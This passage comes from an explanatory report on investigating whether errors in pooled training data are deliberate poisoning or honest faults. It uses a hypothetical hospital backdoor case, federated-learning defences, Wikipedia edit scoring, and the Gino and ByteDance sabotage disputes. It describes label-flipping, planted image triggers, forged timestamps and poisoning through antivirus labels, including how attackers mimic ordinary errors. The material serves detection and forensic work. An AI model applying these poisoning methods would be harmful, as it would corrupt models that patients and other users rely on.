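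2. It removes noise-adders, who add random numbers to their updates. A clustering program groups the remaining short histories, and the smaller group should contain the noise-adders and the unreliable contributors. The server ranks this group by distance from the median of the larger group, finds the widest gap in the ranking and removes everyone beyond it.
3. It removes label-flippers, who relabel one or more classes as another. They share an aim, so their long histories should be similar. The server divides the remaining contributors into two clusters by long history and removes the smaller one.
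4. It identifies the unreliable contributors. The server recalculates the median short history, finds the widest gap in the contributors' cosines with it, and marks everyone below the gap as unreliable.

The order matters because unreliable contributors resemble noise-adders, and they stand out clearly from normal contributors only once the attackers are gone.

Gupta and colleagues simulated 40 contributors over 40 rounds of training on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The 12 mixtures they tried had 12.5 to 47.5 per cent malicious contributors and 2.5 to 10 per cent unreliable ones. Between the mildest and the heaviest attack, the model's accuracy fell by about 0.5 per cent on the digits and by at most 1.5 per cent on the clothing. With GeoMed, an older defence that limits the influence of extreme updates, it fell by 9 to 13 per cent.

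They also report a detection ratio, the share of the 40 rounds in which the server had correctly identified a contributor. MUD-HoG needs a few rounds of history and two matching verdicts in a row, so the ratio cannot exceed 90 per cent. The figures below come from mixtures with 11 attackers and three unreliable contributors.

| Type of contributor | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-flippers | 90% | 90% |
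| Noise-adders | 90% | 90% |
| Label-flippers who changed one class | 87.5% | 85% |
| Label-flippers who changed three classes | 90% | 85% |
| Unreliable contributors | 87.5% | 85% |

The lower figures are due entirely to later detection. The server first identified the groups at 87.5 per cent one round later than the fastest, and those at 85 per cent two rounds later. But the ratio does not include how many normal contributors the server wrongly flagged, which is the number an investigator would need most.

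### Honest mistakes that look like attacks

Gupta and colleagues simulated an unreliable contributor by blurring half of its images and training on a random 30 per cent of its data, without changing its labels. The experiment therefore shows that MUD-HoG can distinguish blurred images from flipped labels, but it does not test whether it can distinguish accidental flips from deliberate ones.

No system that sees only the updates could tell malicious contributors from unreliable ones. An update depends on the current model, the contributor's data and the training procedure, so two contributors with the same wrong labels will send much the same updates, whatever caused the errors. The simulated label-flippers changed every "1" to "7". An honest contributor whose labelling software made the same substitution would end up in the same cluster and be excluded as an attacker.

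An honest mistake could look like sign-flipping. Suppose most hospitals code diseased images as 1 and healthy ones as 0, but one hospital swaps the codes by mistake. An untrained model gives each image a probability p of about 0.5, and an image with label y pushes the model in proportion to y − p. That difference is about +0.5 for a label of 1 and −0.5 for a label of 0, so swapping the codes reverses the hospital's first update. The first step would remove this hospital, although Malkani lists this kind of label-mapping error among ordinary faults.

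The third step also flags contributors as malicious when there has been no attack, because it divides contributors into two clusters and flags the smaller one. Gupta and colleagues tested only mixtures with at least five attackers, so their results don't show what happens when there are none. With ten honest hospitals, the step would probably split them by their largest difference in patients or equipment, and the server would exclude the smaller group.

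Other assumptions limit how far the results apply to a case like Hospital C's. The simulated attackers attacked in every round and made up less than half of the contributors. Gupta and colleagues left out backdoors and acknowledge that MUD-HoG may miss stealthy attacks. Hospital C's 100 wrong labels are only 0.5 per cent of its 20,000 images, so its long history might look normal.

### Newer methods measure noise

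Most methods for handling contributors with wrong labels do not take intent into account. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 methods on artificial label noise, human annotation errors and systematic errors. It lists malicious attackers as one source of wrong labels, alongside cheap automatic labelling and annotators without enough expertise. It groups attackers with "free riders", who supply poor labels because they get too little in return, and treats a contributor with a very high error rate as equivalent to an attacker.

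Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization*, sort contributors into a clean group and a noisy group, then estimate the correct labels for the noisy group. They describe an earlier method, FedNed, in which "malicious" contributors are those with an especially high rate of wrong labels.

*FedSIR* (Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two groups but finds them differently. Each contributor calculates the main direction in which the model's features vary for each class. Wrong labels mix the classes, so these directions overlap more. The server groups contributors by the amount of overlap, and the noisy ones relabel their images with help from the clean ones. The further a noisy contributor's model then moves from the nearest clean one, the less weight it gets. Gholami and colleagues designed the method for completely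 random label noise, whereas Hospital C's errors all run in one direction.

These methods show how noisy a contributor's data are, but not why. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues describe CIAI, a 2024 classifier that does use labels that refer to intent, sorting images into clean ones, ones with unintentional noise and ones with intentional changes. The intentional changes come from known attack algorithms, so CIAI recognises the products of those algorithms. That could help an investigator who suspects calculated pixel changes, but not one who suspects a wrong label that a person typed in.

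### Scoring each error for intent

Abdelmaksoud and colleagues propose software that would judge individual errors in a table of data. Given a list of known errors and a model that uses the data, it would give each error a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that someone made it on purpose. A separate score would measure how much the error changed the model's output. The team has not yet built or tested the software.

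The intent score is a weighted sum of signals:

I(e) = w₁h₁(e) + w₂h₂(e) + … + wₖhₖ(e)

Here e is the error, each h measures one signal and each w is that signal's weight. The main signals are these:

| Signal | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Incentive | The field affects something people want, such as a loan |
| Effect on the outcome | Correcting the error would change the model's prediction |
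| Rarity | The value is unusual for that field |
| Effort against impact | A small change was enough to alter the outcome |
| Distance from the true value | The wrong value is far from the right one, so a typing slip is less likely |
| Consistency | The entry contradicts other records of the same person, or similar people's entries deviate together |

The proposal also considers who could have changed a field. A date of birth or tax number comes from official documents, so an error there probably arose in processing. People report their own income, job title and working hours, and often have a reason to misstate them. Race, gender and education fall between these two groups, because people can alter them only within limits.

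The signals can contradict each other. In the earlier census example, swapping two digits was a tiny change with a large effect, which is suspicious when judged by effort against impact. But the wrong value looks like a typing error, so distance from the true value suggests an innocent mistake. If the two signals scored 0.9 and 0.1 (invented figures), the combined score could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the weights.

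Abdelmaksoud and colleagues plan to adjust the signals' weights without using examples where the contributor's intent is known. The software would give more weight to signals that behave consistently across similar errors, and less to those that dominate the score without leading to useful corrections. Both rules seem sensible, but neither measures whether anyone acted deliberately.

Two further errors in the census example show how much is left to judgement. Changing one man's occupation from protective services to technical support raised his predicted income above $50,000. This change looks better informed than swapped digits, but someone could have chosen the wrong entry from a list. In the other, the researchers lowered the education code of four married men from the Philippines to 5 and erased one man's capital gains. The predictions for all four fell to $50,000 or less. Their written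 education levels were still "Bachelors" or "Masters", so the two columns no longer matched, as might happen after a faulty conversion. But another man with a master's degree kept the correct code, so a fault would have had to affect only some records.

The proposal also targets a different kind of culprit, people who alter data to change how a decision treats them, another person or a group. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues set aside attacks meant to damage a whole model because other researchers already study those. Applying the proposal to training data would also require measuring the effect on the outcome with something like a traceback score, since a training record affects the model's answers about other people.

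At Hospital C, the data-based signals would probably score high, because a small number of wrong labels had a large effect and followed a consistent pattern. A clinic whose reports confused the labelling software would score just as high. Incentive is the signal most likely to distinguish poisoning from an honest defect, and the investigator would have to learn about it from the hospital.

### Attackers who imitate ordinary errors

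Abdelmaksoud and colleagues consider an attacker with partial knowledge, who understands that extreme values attract attention but does not know how the software weighs the signals. They hope the attacker will leave a trace in at least one signal, because evading all of them at once is difficult.

An attacker with full access to the data and the model can copy the patterns, ranges and frequency of ordinary errors. Most of the signals then fail, which the paper describes as approaching the theoretical limit of what anyone can infer about intent. The same limit applies to any test of the data. According to the paper, full access is particularly relevant in federated learning and collaborative data projects, where a contributor may see the shared model or the whole dataset.

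They respond by reporting a score rather than a verdict. This avoids false certainty, but a score of 0.7 would mean little until someone had checked how often errors with that score turn out to be deliberate. Nobody can check that yet, because no dataset records the intent behind real errors. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues plan to insert errors into four public datasets about credit, criminal justice, employment and income, and to label each one as intentional or not. This would test whether the software can recognise manipulation as the researchers imagine it.

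### Good faith on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has labels for real behaviour because its volunteers have judged whether edits were made in good faith. Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, describe a service that automatically scored edits for patrollers, the volunteers who check new changes. Patrollers wanted to treat harmful edits by people who seemed interested only in causing damage differently from those by people who were trying to help but made a mistake or broke a rule they did not know. Newcomers often belonged to the second group and needed advice.

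The ORES team asked volunteers to judge separately whether each edit was damaging and whether it was made in good faith. The labelling form hid the editor's identity to reduce prejudice against certain kinds of editor. The team then trained one model on each set of labels, so patrollers could search for vandalism or for well-meant mistakes.

Halfaker and Geiger report that, in a set of 19,445 labelled edits, the English damage model flagged 412 of the 743 damaging ones (55 per cent) and 713 of the 18,702 harmless ones (4 per cent). Nearly two-thirds of the flagged edits were harmless. With a lower threshold, the model could catch about 75 per cent of the damaging edits while sending patrollers only 12 per cent of all edits to review. Its flags are very helpful to patrollers who will check each flagged edit anyway, but they would be a poor basis for punishing anyone.

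A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia built a program, PatruBOT, that undid any edit whose damage score exceeded a threshold. Confused editors complained, other volunteers checked its decisions, and an administrator blocked the program for making too many mistakes.

The models still used the editor's identity, even though it was hidden from the labellers. An early version of the damage model was biased against unregistered and new editors. Halfaker and Geiger tested this by rescoring the same edits while changing only the information about the editor. When every editor was marked as unregistered or new, the early model flagged nearly all the edits as damaging. A different type of model could still separate good edits from bad ones, though the editor's status still had some effect on its scores. In one example, the estimated chance of damage was 6.1 per cent if the editor was registered and 8.8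 per cent if not.

The same test would be useful for any software that scores contributors. An investigator could alter the contributor's name, size or length of membership, keep the data the same and see whether the score changes.

Halfaker also suggested looking at a person's record over time. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Studies* quotes him as saying that a run of bad scores probably indicates a vandal, while a couple of bad scores among good ones suggests good faith. This is reasonable for someone who makes many separate edits, but it could mislead an investigator of training data, because someone planting a backdoor would want to hide a few harmful examples among thousands of good ones.

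### What replaced the good-faith model

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, has stopped improving the damage and good-faith models. It recommends a newer family of models called Revert Risk, which give a single score for how likely other editors are to undo an edit. According to its *ORES* documentation, the older models depended on fairly small sets of hand-labelled edits, which made it hard to retrain them or add languages, whereas reverts are available in every language without extra work. The Foundation reports that the new models predict reverts better than the old damage model in almost all situations, although they miss some vandalism that ORES caught.

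Another reason given in the documentation is that the scores for damage and good faith had a very strong inverse correlation, from which the Foundation concluded that people tended to treat good faith as the opposite of damage. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019), a study of people who edit Wikipedia through the anonymity network Tor, found a similar pattern, and its graphs of the two scores were so alike that it included only one. Volunteers answered separate questions about damage and good faith, but their answers about good faith apparently added little information.

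A revert contains even less information about intent, since it records only that somebody undid an edit. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of this kind trained on edits in 47 languages. The data included edit wars, in which people repeatedly undo one another's changes. About half of the reverted edits in these disputes are good-faith attempts to remove vandalism, but software cannot easily identify them. The researchers filtered out reverts that someone else had immediately undone, so the model did not learn from many of the cases where intent was hardest to judge.

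### Why there is no ground truth for intent

A good-faith label records what a volunteer believed about an editor's intent. Suppose that x is the edit, z is what the editor really intended and L is the label. A volunteer who sees only the edit has no separate access to the intention, so

P(L given x and z) = P(L given x)

The label adds no information about the editor's intent beyond what the edit itself contains. A model trained on such labels learns to predict how volunteers interpret edits. If a vandal changes a date by one year and everyone takes it for a slip, the label will be "good faith", and a model that predicts "good faith" will be scored as correct. The same would happen if a panel of experts labelled suspicious training data as poisoned or honest, because software that matched the panel perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes.

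Gupta and colleagues assigned the roles in their simulated attacks, so they knew which contributors were malicious, but the contributors' behaviour was artificial. The attackers followed simple rules, and the honest contributors never mislabelled anything by accident.

A better dataset would contain real cases in which someone established the cause by other means, such as a confession or an access log. It would still be skewed, because careful attackers are less likely to be caught, and some of their work would probably be mislabeled as honest error.

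The test would also have to be large. Software that wrongly flags one honest contributor in 100 as malicious has a 74 per cent chance of making no false accusations in 30 honest cases (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). To show with 95 per cent confidence that its false-accusation rate is below 1 per cent, the software would have to correctly clear about 300 honest contributors in a row, all of them with defective data like Hospital C's. Measuring how many attackers it catches would also require confirmed poisoning cases, and few are on record.

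## Evidence from records, access, motive and conduct

Several explanations still fit Hospital C's images and labels, and studying the same data more closely will not distinguish between them. Records from outside the training set often can, because explanations that fit the same 800 images may predict different things about the hospital's archive, its computer logs and the people who handled the files. A saboteur who could shape every training example may have had no access to those records, or may not have thought of them.

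Disputes over research data and over sabotage inside a company provide detailed examples of such evidence. In 2023 a Harvard Business School committee found one of the school's professors, Francesca Gino, responsible for misconduct in four studies (Isaac, *Harvard Business School Investigation Report Recommended Firing Francesca Gino*). Gino denies it. In 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had fired an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models (Fortune, 2024). The intern, Tian Keyu, admits stopping one colleague's programs but denies poisoning anything.

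### Comparing examples with their source records

The investigator starts by matching each contributed example with its source record and listing every difference. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, does this for one of the Gino studies. Simmons is not neutral, because he and two fellow bloggers had raised the allegations against Gino, who had sued them for defamation. But anyone can repeat the comparison from the published files.

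In the study, 599 people wrote about their hopes, their duties or the previous day. They then rated how "dirty" or "inauthentic" a networking event made them feel. The researchers predicted the highest ratings in the duties group and the lowest in the hopes group. Harvard's investigators compared the file Gino had posted online with the one in her account on Qualtrics, a survey platform. The Qualtrics file had no participant numbers, but each person's essay was unique, so the investigators could match the rows by the text.

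The posted file and the Qualtrics file differed in 168 rows, and 104 of those differences affected the ratings of the event. Ratings in the posted file were higher for 88 people in the duties group and lower for 16 in the hopes group. The predicted effect appeared only in the posted file.

The direction of the changes is strong evidence against an assistant's honest mistake. It is slightly weaker than it looks, because 76 of the 88 people whose ratings rose had started with the lowest possible score on every item, so any error would have raised them. But a mistake is much harder to reconcile with scores that rose only in one group, fell only in another and stayed the same in the third. A single slip in a spreadsheet sorted by group could corrupt one group's scores, but it would not also move another group's scores in the opposite direction.

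Gino's other defence was that the posted file was genuine and that someone had altered the data in her Qualtrics account. The differences between the two files did not show which one was false, so Simmons compared the ratings with participants' written descriptions of the event, which whoever changed the ratings had probably left alone. One participant wrote that the event felt "dirty", but rated it as not dirty at all in the posted file. In the Qualtrics file, the same person's rating was the highest possible. Across the altered rows, harsh words went with harsh ratings in the Qualtrics file and with mild ratings in the posted one. An intruder who changed the Qualtrics file would therefore have had to turn nonsensical answers into sensible ones.

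Hospitals also hold records that a forger might overlook. Doctors often treat a large collapsed lung by putting a drain into the chest, which leaves traces in nursing notes, supply orders and later scans. If Hospital C's label and written report are both "no finding" but doctors inserted a drain the same afternoon, somebody misread the scan or changed the report.

A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a radiologist correcting a report after the export or a privacy program altering the image. The originals may also be gone. According to Fortune (2023), Gino's lawyers disputed the alleged discrepancies in one retracted paper, arguing that no original data were available. Missing originals are weak evidence of guilt unless the contributor had a duty to keep them and other records of the same age survive.

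### Version histories, timestamps and logs

If a label differs from its source record, a version history may show when it changed and which account changed it. An access log may show who opened the file that day. People can alter any of these records, so they are most convincing when they agree across separate systems.

One file in the Gino case shows how this works. In October 2023 Gino announced that she had found a spreadsheet proving that Harvard had used the wrong data for another of the studies. Harvard says she fabricated the spreadsheet. Simonsohn (2026), another of the bloggers Gino sued, sets out the findings of Julian Ackert, a forensic expert Harvard hired, in *Metadata Falsificada*.

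Harvard had copied Gino's work laptop in 2021 and again in 2024. The spreadsheet was only in the 2024 copy. The 2021 copy had a file with the same name in the same folder, but with different contents. Excel's record inside the new file gave 23 September 2023 as the date it was last saved, but the laptop's catalogue gave 17 July 2010. Simonsohn explains that saving a spreadsheet updates both dates and copying it updates only the catalogue's, so the catalogue's date can never be earlier than Excel's. Ackert concluded that someone had set the catalogue's date back by hand.

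The laptop's activity log also shows that on 23 September 2023 someone opened the laptop at 5:31 pm, plugged in a USB drive a minute later and, 18 seconds after that, copied the spreadsheet over the older file. Gino has sworn that the file is genuine, that she found it among papers and materials from her old office, and that neither she nor anyone acting for her backdated it. The log shows which laptop was used and when, but an investigator needs other evidence to establish who used it.

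Making every date and log agree is much harder than changing one date. Ackert could compare the two versions only because Harvard had copied the laptop early. An investigator at Hospital C should likewise copy the servers, backups and logs before telling anyone there which images are suspect.

Tian's former colleagues at ByteDance also allege that he forged timestamps. In a long document published in October 2026, they accuse him of using a script that replaced system files and then restored their old modification times, so that the damage looked like random faults, according to a summary on the Chinese news site Phoenix, *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (凤凰网, 2026). Programs normally shuffle training data in an order that engineers can reproduce. According to another summary, on the site Huxiu, the colleagues say that Tian tied the order to the current time, so nobody could rerun the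 training and replay a failure (虎嗅网, *AI创业，道德有价值吗？*, 2026). These are one side's claims, and both practices have honest uses. Backup programs preserve old timestamps, and many programmers use the clock to start a random shuffle.

Records can also be wrong by accident. A move to a new server may give thousands of files the same date, and a scanner's clock may be an hour off. Many systems also delete their logs after a few weeks or months. According to Poets&Quants' *What Harvard Business School's Investigation Report On Francesca Gino Failed To Reveal* (2024), Gino could not obtain the sign-in or activity logs for her Qualtrics account. Those logs would have been the most direct test of her claim that someone else had altered the data. Simmons finds it implausible that an intruder could have left no trace, but that argument is weak unless someone has examined the logs where a trace would appear.

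### Who could have made the change, and who knew

To narrow the list of suspects, the investigator finds the last clean version of the data and the first altered one, and asks who had access to the files in between. Simonsohn describes a case where this interval was unusually short. On a Friday in July 2010, a research assistant emailed Gino the results of an experiment with 98 participants. Gino saved the file at 6:43 pm on Saturday. By 4:30 pm on Sunday she had sent her co-authors results from a version with 101 participants and many changed values. Nine days later the assistant happened to send the same data again, still without the changes, which would be odd if the assistant had made them.

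A short interval does not rule out a shared password or a borrowed computer. Hospital logs have the same weakness, because staff on a busy ward may all use whichever account is open. The investigator can compare the log with duty rosters, door records and the location of the machine.

A motive and an opportunity do not prove that someone tampered with data. Gino named a colleague as the likely culprit, and the Harvard committee accepted that this person might have had negative feelings towards her and the ability to change the data. But it rejected her explanation because she had not supplied enough evidence. A contributor suspected of poisoning deserves the same protection, since almost everyone who handles data could have altered it and many of them will have quarrelled with somebody.

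Poisoning also requires some idea of how the data will be used, so an easy test is to check when the labels were entered. If the 100 wrong labels were already in Hospital C's database before anyone proposed pooling the X-rays, whoever entered them was not targeting this model. They might still have been targeting an earlier one or hiding something from the hospital, so tampering would remain possible.

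If the labels changed after the hospital joined, the investigator can ask who knew about the project. Many people may have had innocent reasons to know, including everyone who worked on the export. The investigator may also not find everyone who knew, because a conversation in a corridor leaves no record. Someone who poisons public data doesn't need to know which model will use it.

### Who gained

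The altered ratings in the Gino study supported the published hypothesis, which suggests that someone changed them deliberately. This doesn't show who did it, because every co-author benefits when a paper's prediction is confirmed. The case against Gino in particular depends on whose files changed and when.

In the ByteDance case, the company and its former intern, Tian, disagree about the motive. The company blamed dissatisfaction with how the team shared its resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). In a podcast interview reported in 杨's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026), Tian says that another intern kept shutting down colleagues' programs, that managers did nothing, and that he retaliated by stopping that intern's programs about five times in ten days.

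The former colleagues say the sabotage began in March 2024 and lasted until the end of July. They say someone first damaged a file of model weights that LlamaGen, a small image project, used to process text, and that training recovered only after the project's lead downloaded a fresh copy. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) argues that Tian's motive cannot explain this. LlamaGen used fewer than 100 processors, so there was no monopoly to protest against at that time, and ruined training runs waste computing power without freeing it for anyone else.

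The argument is good if the colleagues are right about what happened. If Tian only stopped one person's programs five times, his explanation fits the facts well enough. An investigator therefore has to establish what someone did before judging whether a motive explains it.

At Hospital C, someone might gain by discrediting the shared model, for example because they sell a competing one. A staff member might want to embarrass a manager. An annotator paid by the image gains from working quickly, which points to fabrication. The doctor whose patients have had too many accidental lung collapses gains from hiding them. But accidents benefit people too, so a rival company's gain from the shared model's failure is not by itself a reason to think the company caused it. People can also conceal payments and friendships, and it is easy to suggest a false motive once someone is under suspicion.

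### Whether anyone exploited the flaw

Someone who plants a trigger may intend to use it, so the investigator can collect the scans on which the deployed model failed and ask each hospital whether its equipment produced the marker. If the marker appears on a scan from a hospital whose equipment doesn't produce it, somebody may have added it to make the model miss a collapsed lung.

Early tests of the marker may be more revealing. Suppose the model's logs show that one user submitted the same X-ray with and without it, months before anyone reported the problem. That user already suspected what the marker did. A hospital's safety team might run the same test, but it would normally report the result.

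Even clear exploitation shows only what the exploiter intended. People can discover and use a natural backdoor, as they could with the tennis ball that misled ordinary image models, so the investigator still needs to link the exploiter to the person who changed the data. Someone could also stage an attack to incriminate Hospital C. A lack of exploitation is even weaker evidence. If a saboteur wanted to harm patients, ordinary scans with the marker would trigger the backdoor without anyone touching the model again. Many operators also delete the images submitted to a model, for good privacy reasons, which removes evidence of any exploitation.

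### Conduct when questioned

A contributor who reports a defect before anyone complains, supplies the original files and helps repair the model behaves as an honest contributor would. A guilty contributor might do the same to look honest, or might admit to a careless export to avoid a search for something worse. A voluntary report is most convincing when it exposes the contributor to checks that could have proved the contributor's guilt.

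Deleting or forging records after an inquiry begins is more serious. Harvard accuses Gino of destroying evidence as well as fabricating the spreadsheet. If a court accepts this, it will have strong evidence about her conduct in 2023 and somewhat weaker evidence about the original data, because frightened people sometimes conceal a mistake or try to strengthen a true story. The investigator should also rule out routine deletion by checking whether the hospital's usual schedule would have erased the files on that date and whether anyone had yet told its staff to keep them.

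People's accounts may change as well. Company insiders quoted in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (Phoenix, 凤凰网, 2026) say that Tian at first denied the attacks, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. Tian now admits stopping the programs, but he says he never told the company he had done nothing wrong, only that he was not the villain the rumours described. The two sides therefore disagree about whether his story changed. An investigator should ask for dated written statements at the first interview, which would settle this kind of dispute.

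An honest person's story can change too, because people misremember and then see the logs. A lawyer may also advise an innocent client to say nothing. When a story changes, it is more useful to look at whether the person adds details that the investigator can check or admits only what the latest evidence forces them to.

### When the law forbids opening the data

Hospital C may refuse to show anyone its original scans. Privacy law restricts who can see patients' records, so an honest hospital might have to refuse. A hospital with something to hide would also refuse, so the investigator can't tell from the refusal whether Hospital C is honest.

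The investigator can instead request a check that the hospital is allowed to provide, such as having an examiner bound by confidentiality work on site and report only how many of the 800 originals have the marker. If the hospital published a cryptographic commitment to its dataset, the examiner could also confirm that the training images on the hospital's server are the ones it contributed. The examiner should choose the records on the spot and compare some of them with backups, because a dishonest hospital could prepare a false archive.

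It is fairer to put this request to all ten hospitals. If the other nine agree and Hospital C refuses without naming a law that prevents it from agreeing, the refusal is evidence that it is hiding something. It could still be hiding carelessness, because a hospital that expects patients to sue has a reason to keep outsiders away from its records. An invented legal excuse would be stronger evidence than the refusal itself.

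In the Gino case, Simonsohn reports that a former colleague who had advised Gino declined to answer questions about the disputed spreadsheet, citing attorney-client privilege. Gino's husband gave the same reason, and a judge ordered him to answer a question. People with nothing to hide may still use their right to stay silent, so it makes more sense to have a judge decide whether the privilege applies than to guess what the silence means.

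### How the Gino and ByteDance cases stand

Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims against the university without a trial (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). The judge found that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis" but emphasised that the ruling did not determine whether Gino had committed misconduct.

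Later that month Gino asked the judge to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract. She argues that Harvard's finding about the 2020 study with the altered ratings relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disputed (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). The comparison of the two files does not depend on that timeline, but identifying who changed them might. Harvard's claim that Gino gave it a falsified dataset is still pending, as is its request for penalties over destroyed evidence. The court is expected to hold a hearing on the evidence before ruling on the penalties.

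ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and made Tian forfeit his wages, an outcome he says he accepts. ByteDance has appealed, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), and the appeal was still under way in October 2026. Even by Tian's own account, his conduct would breach most internship contracts, so the award does not show whether the longer list of allegations is true.

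No court has yet made a finding about what the accused person intended in either case, despite years of work in one of them and two copies of the same laptop. Partners in a shared model will usually have less evidence.

### Honest contributors with a poisoned source

Sometimes the poisoner's intent is public. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to code full of deliberate errors. The owners can hide these links in their pages for AI companies' data-collecting programs to find. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's stated aim to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An investigator who traced bad code to these links would not have to infer the founders' intent.

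The contributor's intent would still be uncertain. A company that collected the pages automatically would have passed on the poison unknowingly, and a website's owner might not know that someone else had added the link. Declarations can also be jokes or false boasts. Reddit told AdNews in August 2026 that it had taken no action against the forum r/poisonai because the forum was "clearly satire" (*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, 2026). The same article describes a coordinated campaign of false posts that caused DuckDuckGo's AI search summaries to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

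Poison Fountain has had no comparable ending. Landymore wrote a week after the launch that nobody knew how widely website owners would adopt it or how easily AI companies could filter it out. AdNews does not mention the project but found that similar groups were still active seven months later.

A hidden poisoner can also make an honest contributor look responsible. Companies that build malware detectors often train them on files labelled by antivirus products, collected through services such as VirusTotal. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can alter a file slightly so that antivirus products mislabel it, while the file still looks much the same to a model that later trains on it. Anyone who then collects the file and its label in good faith adds poison to the dataset.

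The researchers used 13 antivirus products to label files for eight kinds of detector. For each program the attacker wanted the detector to misjudge, poisoned files made up 0.06 per cent of the training data. The detectors misjudged 92 per cent of these programs, and their performance on ordinary files hardly changed. The experiment assumed that the victim would collect the attacker's files, which might not happen in practice.

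In a test on VirusTotal itself, altering 30 harmless programs raised their average number of detections from zero to 25.9, enough for many dataset builders to label them as malware. Altering 30 malicious programs lowered their average from 52.4 to 29.4, but most builders would still have labelled them as malware.

In the finished dataset, these labels look like the mistakes that antivirus products normally make. Comparing them with the source records doesn't help, because the contributor copied each label exactly as the antivirus products gave it. The contributor's logs would contain nothing unusual, and nobody there would have a motive to poison the data.

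The investigator has to trace the suspect files back to before they were labelled. A human analyst can check whether the files are malicious, and the labelling service may know who submitted them. A burst of nearly identical files from one account would be suspicious, although software companies also submit many versions of their own programs. The investigator should also check whether the account belongs to the contributor, who could have sent altered files to the service, collected them again with false labels, and then blamed the service.

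An outside firm or an AI tool might have labelled Hospital C's X-rays. If so, someone could have fooled the labeller without entering the hospital's network, and the hospital's records would still match its contribution.

### The original scans at Hospital C

Nobody has yet looked at the original scans behind Hospital C's 800 marked images. An examiner who does not know the labels should retrieve the scans from the archive and any backups, and record whether each one contains the marker. The result would distinguish between several of the remaining explanations.

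| Explanation | Is the marker in the original scan? | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A follow-up clinic uses the marker, and software misreads its reports | Yes | Whether the misleading phrase appears in the 100 mislabelled cases and not in the other 20 |
| An earlier AI tool learned to treat the marker as a sign of health | Yes | Whether the tool makes the same 100 mistakes again |
| A doctor falsified records to hide accidents | Probably yes | Whether someone edited the reports, and whether the patients had chest drains |
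| A clerk covered patients' names | No | Whether a name lies under the marker, and what caused the wrong labels |
| Someone pasted in a trigger | No | Which account changed the images, and when |
| An insider used a marker that was already there | Yes | Who changed the labels or chose the images |

**If the marker is absent from the originals**, something added it on the way to the shared dataset. This makes a planted trigger much more likely, but the investigator should run the export again before drawing that conclusion. Some imaging systems store annotations separately from the picture and merge the two on export, so an honest marker could be missing from the stored image and present in every exported copy. If the new export has no marker, a person or an unrecorded program added it to the shared copies. If the marker covers a name, a clerk may have added it to protect privacy. That explanation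 fails if the marker covers only empty background.

The investigator would still have to find out who did it, and the logs may not show whether it was the hospital's own staff, an intruder or an outside supplier.

Finding the marker in the originals would rule out the simplest attack, in which someone pasted a trigger into the exported images without altering the archive. Backups from before the project would reveal any change to the archive. The 100 wrong labels and the absence of every disease except collapsed lungs would still need an explanation.

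The examiner may also find the marker in the originals of the 680 healthy chests but not in those of the 120 collapsed lungs. In that case, somebody probably copied a real marker onto the scans that the model was supposed to miss, since it is hard to think of an accident that would have this result.

The hardest culprit to catch is an insider who noticed that one clinic's scans already had a distinctive marker. That person could poison the data by changing 100 labels, without editing any image. Comparing the labels with the written reports should still reveal the change. Suppose a report plainly describes a collapsed lung and the export software reads it correctly, but the label doesn't match. Then someone changed the label afterwards, and the database may have recorded which account was used.

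A more careful insider would not even need to change the labels. If they knew that the software misread certain reports from the clinic, they could select those cases for the shared dataset, add healthy patients with the same marker and leave out everyone with pneumonia. Every scan and report would be genuine, and a rerun would reproduce all 100 errors. The only trace might be the database search that selected the images, with the name of the person who wrote it. That search could also be innocent. The partners may have asked Hospital C for more scans of collapsed lungs and healthy chests because the pool had too few, and their emails would show whether they did.

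## Weighing the evidence for and against intent

Before anyone opens Hospital C's archive, the investigator can work out how far each possible result should change the verdict. The method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the probability of the evidence under that explanation. Dividing each product by the total of all the products gives new probabilities that add up to one:

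P(explanation given evidence) = P(explanation) × P(evidence given explanation) / total of these products

All the probabilities for Hospital C below are invented for illustration.

### The calculation for Hospital C

Suppose the investigator considers four explanations and assigns each a starting probability. An honest fault, meaning a defect that a careful hospital could also have suffered, gets 0.80. Carelessness, which includes recklessness, gets 0.15. Malice by the contributor, meaning that someone at Hospital C poisoned the data, gets 0.03. Outside intrusion, meaning that someone else broke in and poisoned it, gets 0.02.

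The first piece of evidence is that the wrong labels cluster on the marked images. The investigator gives this a probability of 0.3 under honest fault or carelessness and 0.9 under malice or intrusion. The 0.3 is fairly high because a fault that scattered its errors would probably have done no visible harm, so nobody would be investigating it. Multiplying the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the evidence under it gives 0.24, 0.045, 0.027 and 0.018, which add up to 0.33. The probability of malice by the contributor is now 0.027 / 0.33, or about 8 per cent.

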